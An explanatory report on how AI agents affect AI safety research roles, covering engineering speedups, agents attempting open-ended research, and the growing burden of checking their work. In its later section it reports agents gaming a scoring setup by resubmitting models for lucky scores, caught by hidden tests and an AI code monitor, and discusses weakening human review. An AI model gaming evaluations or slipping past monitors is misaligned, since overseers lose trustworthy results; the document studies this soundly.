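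The company also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test resembles the implementation part of a research engineer's job much more than the design part of a scientist's.

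OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments had noticed fewer people coming, and one had stopped holding them. This is unusually direct evidence of lower demand for one kind of engineering help. But the team that stopped still had work to do, improving the company's systems in other ways.

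Agents still often needed human help. Among the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half required at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't show how much work was left for people, because it counts a task with one intervention the same as a task with ten. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. That is consistent with people still doing most of the planning, but a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, so agents could do a lot of planning without writing much.

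*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. In March the share was 1%, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. A research engineer does much the same for a scientist, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude chose a quarter of Anthropic's research questions.

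None of these figures measures how much faster the research itself is going. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since records began in January 2025, but the company had also acquired much more computing power. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called the evidence on automated research mixed and noted that tests of research engineering leave out real obstacles such as unclear goals and the long wait to learn whether an improvement worked.

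### Whether senior engineers gain more

Better evidence on senior and junior engineers comes from an ordinary software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of 802 of the company's developers before and after each began using AI tools. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

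The average developer at one company submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Other things also changed over that period, so the researchers more cautiously estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The gains varied less with seniority than MATS's interviewees might have expected. Adopting AI raised output by about 27% for developers in the lowest tier, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the staff engineers above them, but the differences between tiers were not statistically significant. This doesn't refute the interviewees, because a junior's merged pull request counts as output even if the code is tangled. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise after they adopted AI, but bad design can take years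 to cause trouble.

Managers gained the most, about 86%, apparently because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. Similarly, a research lead in safety who stopped programming years ago might be able to run small experiments again without waiting for an engineer. That would reduce demand for engineers, especially at small organisations.

AI also raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Small safety experiments often start from new code, while implementation roles at frontier labs involve large systems that many teams have built over years. Agents might therefore replace engineers on small experiments sooner than in implementation roles. However, agents can also do well with a large existing system. In one example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April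 2026 that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

### When agents tried to do the scientist's job

The results of two 2026 experiments seem to conflict on whether agents can do research as well as engineering. Both experiments used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, but the tasks were very different.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer open-ended research questions. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and graphics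 processors for its experiments. One of each paper's original authors then graded the agent's version as if reviewing it for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted before the test that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

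The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' first ideas, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for could not exist. Another AI system reviewed the drafts and rejected every one, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent.

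So the agents had enough ideas, but they were bad at judging whether a test was strong enough to justify dropping an idea and whether a result was worth a paper. Both judgements are part of research taste.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to a runaway degree, as they acknowledged. They published the reviews, and they repeated one of the tests using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and companies have released better ones since. Even so, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

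In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents problems for which people had already decided how to measure success. The problems were ten known faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, received a score, and tried again. Agents could also read each other's results and build on each other's code.

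For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The scoring also disadvantaged anyone with a single attempt. A method scored zero unless it improved every one of three to five tests without damaging the model's general abilities. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero. An agent that scored zero could find out which test it had failed and fix the problem.

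The team also ran 30 searches that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This result is more worrying for scientists, because a scientist who suggests a method may add little on problems like these. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for a researcher's full eight hours.

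But people had chosen the faults, defined each one precisely and selected tests that would be hard to cheat. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score to measure whether they were getting closer to a good answer.

The two experiments therefore suggest that the scientist's role may split. Scientists who mainly propose improvements to known methods could be as easy to replace as engineers who mainly implement them. Scientists who can turn a vague worry into something measurable would become more valuable, since agents can then do much of the remaining work. MATS's interviewees predicted something similar for Connectors. This possible split is also a reason to doubt that "research taste" will gain or lose value as a whole.

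Agents are also getting better at some of the judgements involved. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

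*TasteVal* (2026) introduces a broader test that compares models with human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. The test provides the research problem, so a model could beat the experts without showing that it can choose one.

### Checking as the next limit

The software company reached the checking limit from the invented example within months. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. He and colleagues found that the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI systems reviewed about 84% of changes by the end of that period, up from 19%.

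The company coped by checking less carefully and letting AI do more of the checking. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, so this may have been a reasonable choice for an ordinary software product. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and it has an AI reviewer read every proposed change. It estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on its website. If AI reviewers improve, checking could stop limiting how much code a laboratory can use.

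But mistakes in safety research may be harder to notice than mistakes in a product like a website, where users complain when something breaks. A flawed experiment can still produce a convincing graph. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could contain serious errors even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone. Many of the tasks have no clear right answer and are hard to supervise, so people and agents might miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that a new model was safe.

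Agents sometimes cheat as well. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from those 39 attempts, but they had worked hard to make cheating difficult, with hidden tests and an AI monitor that read the code before each run. A small non-profit might not have anyone who knows how to build such safeguards.

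Checking agents' work takes skills from both roles. The graders rejected the papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned mainly because of the choice of data and the conclusions, and an engineer could have inspected the code without finding those problems. But a scientist who can't follow the code may not notice that an experiment measured something other than what was intended. The AI Security Institute now requires both its scientists and its engineers to be able to check agents' work.

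People can also lose the habit of checking. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that his colleagues were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research", and that he barely looked at raw code anymore. Bodkin and colleagues, who quote him, also found that people in leading open-source AI projects made fewer review comments per line of code as output grew. They propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI, and that the work stop if they can't. Companies that adopted this rule would need enough people who understood their projects, however many AI agents they had.

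It may also become harder to train such people. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who found that developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, the AI didn't make them much faster. If employers hire fewer juniors, and those they do hire learn less from the work, in ten years there will be fewer experienced people to check agents' work.

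### Whether hiring has changed yet

So far, there is more evidence of change in the work than in safety hiring. Fewer of Anthropic's new technical hires are junior, which the company attributes to its AI agents. This matches the interviewees' forecast, but the figures are the company's own and don't separate scientists from engineers.

In the podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, from The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd of MATS said demand for Iterators is beginning to change because organisations are growing and coding agents are lowering the engineering barrier to research. A lower barrier should help people with good ideas but weak programming skills, such as a physicist or mathematician who would once have needed an engineer. It should also let more people do an Iterator's job, so Iterators could become easier to find even if employers wanted just as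 many.

Employers are still looking for engineers. In spring 2026, when Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, the company moved product engineers to security work, which suggests that agents could not do that work without them. The research engineer job on its Safeguards Labs team includes much of a scientist's work, so employers may keep hiring "research engineers" long after they stop needing people just to implement other people's designs.

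Sorting job adverts by task and year could show whether this is happening. The forecast of fewer junior jobs covers late 2027 to late 2030, so continued hiring of juniors in 2026 would not prove it wrong.
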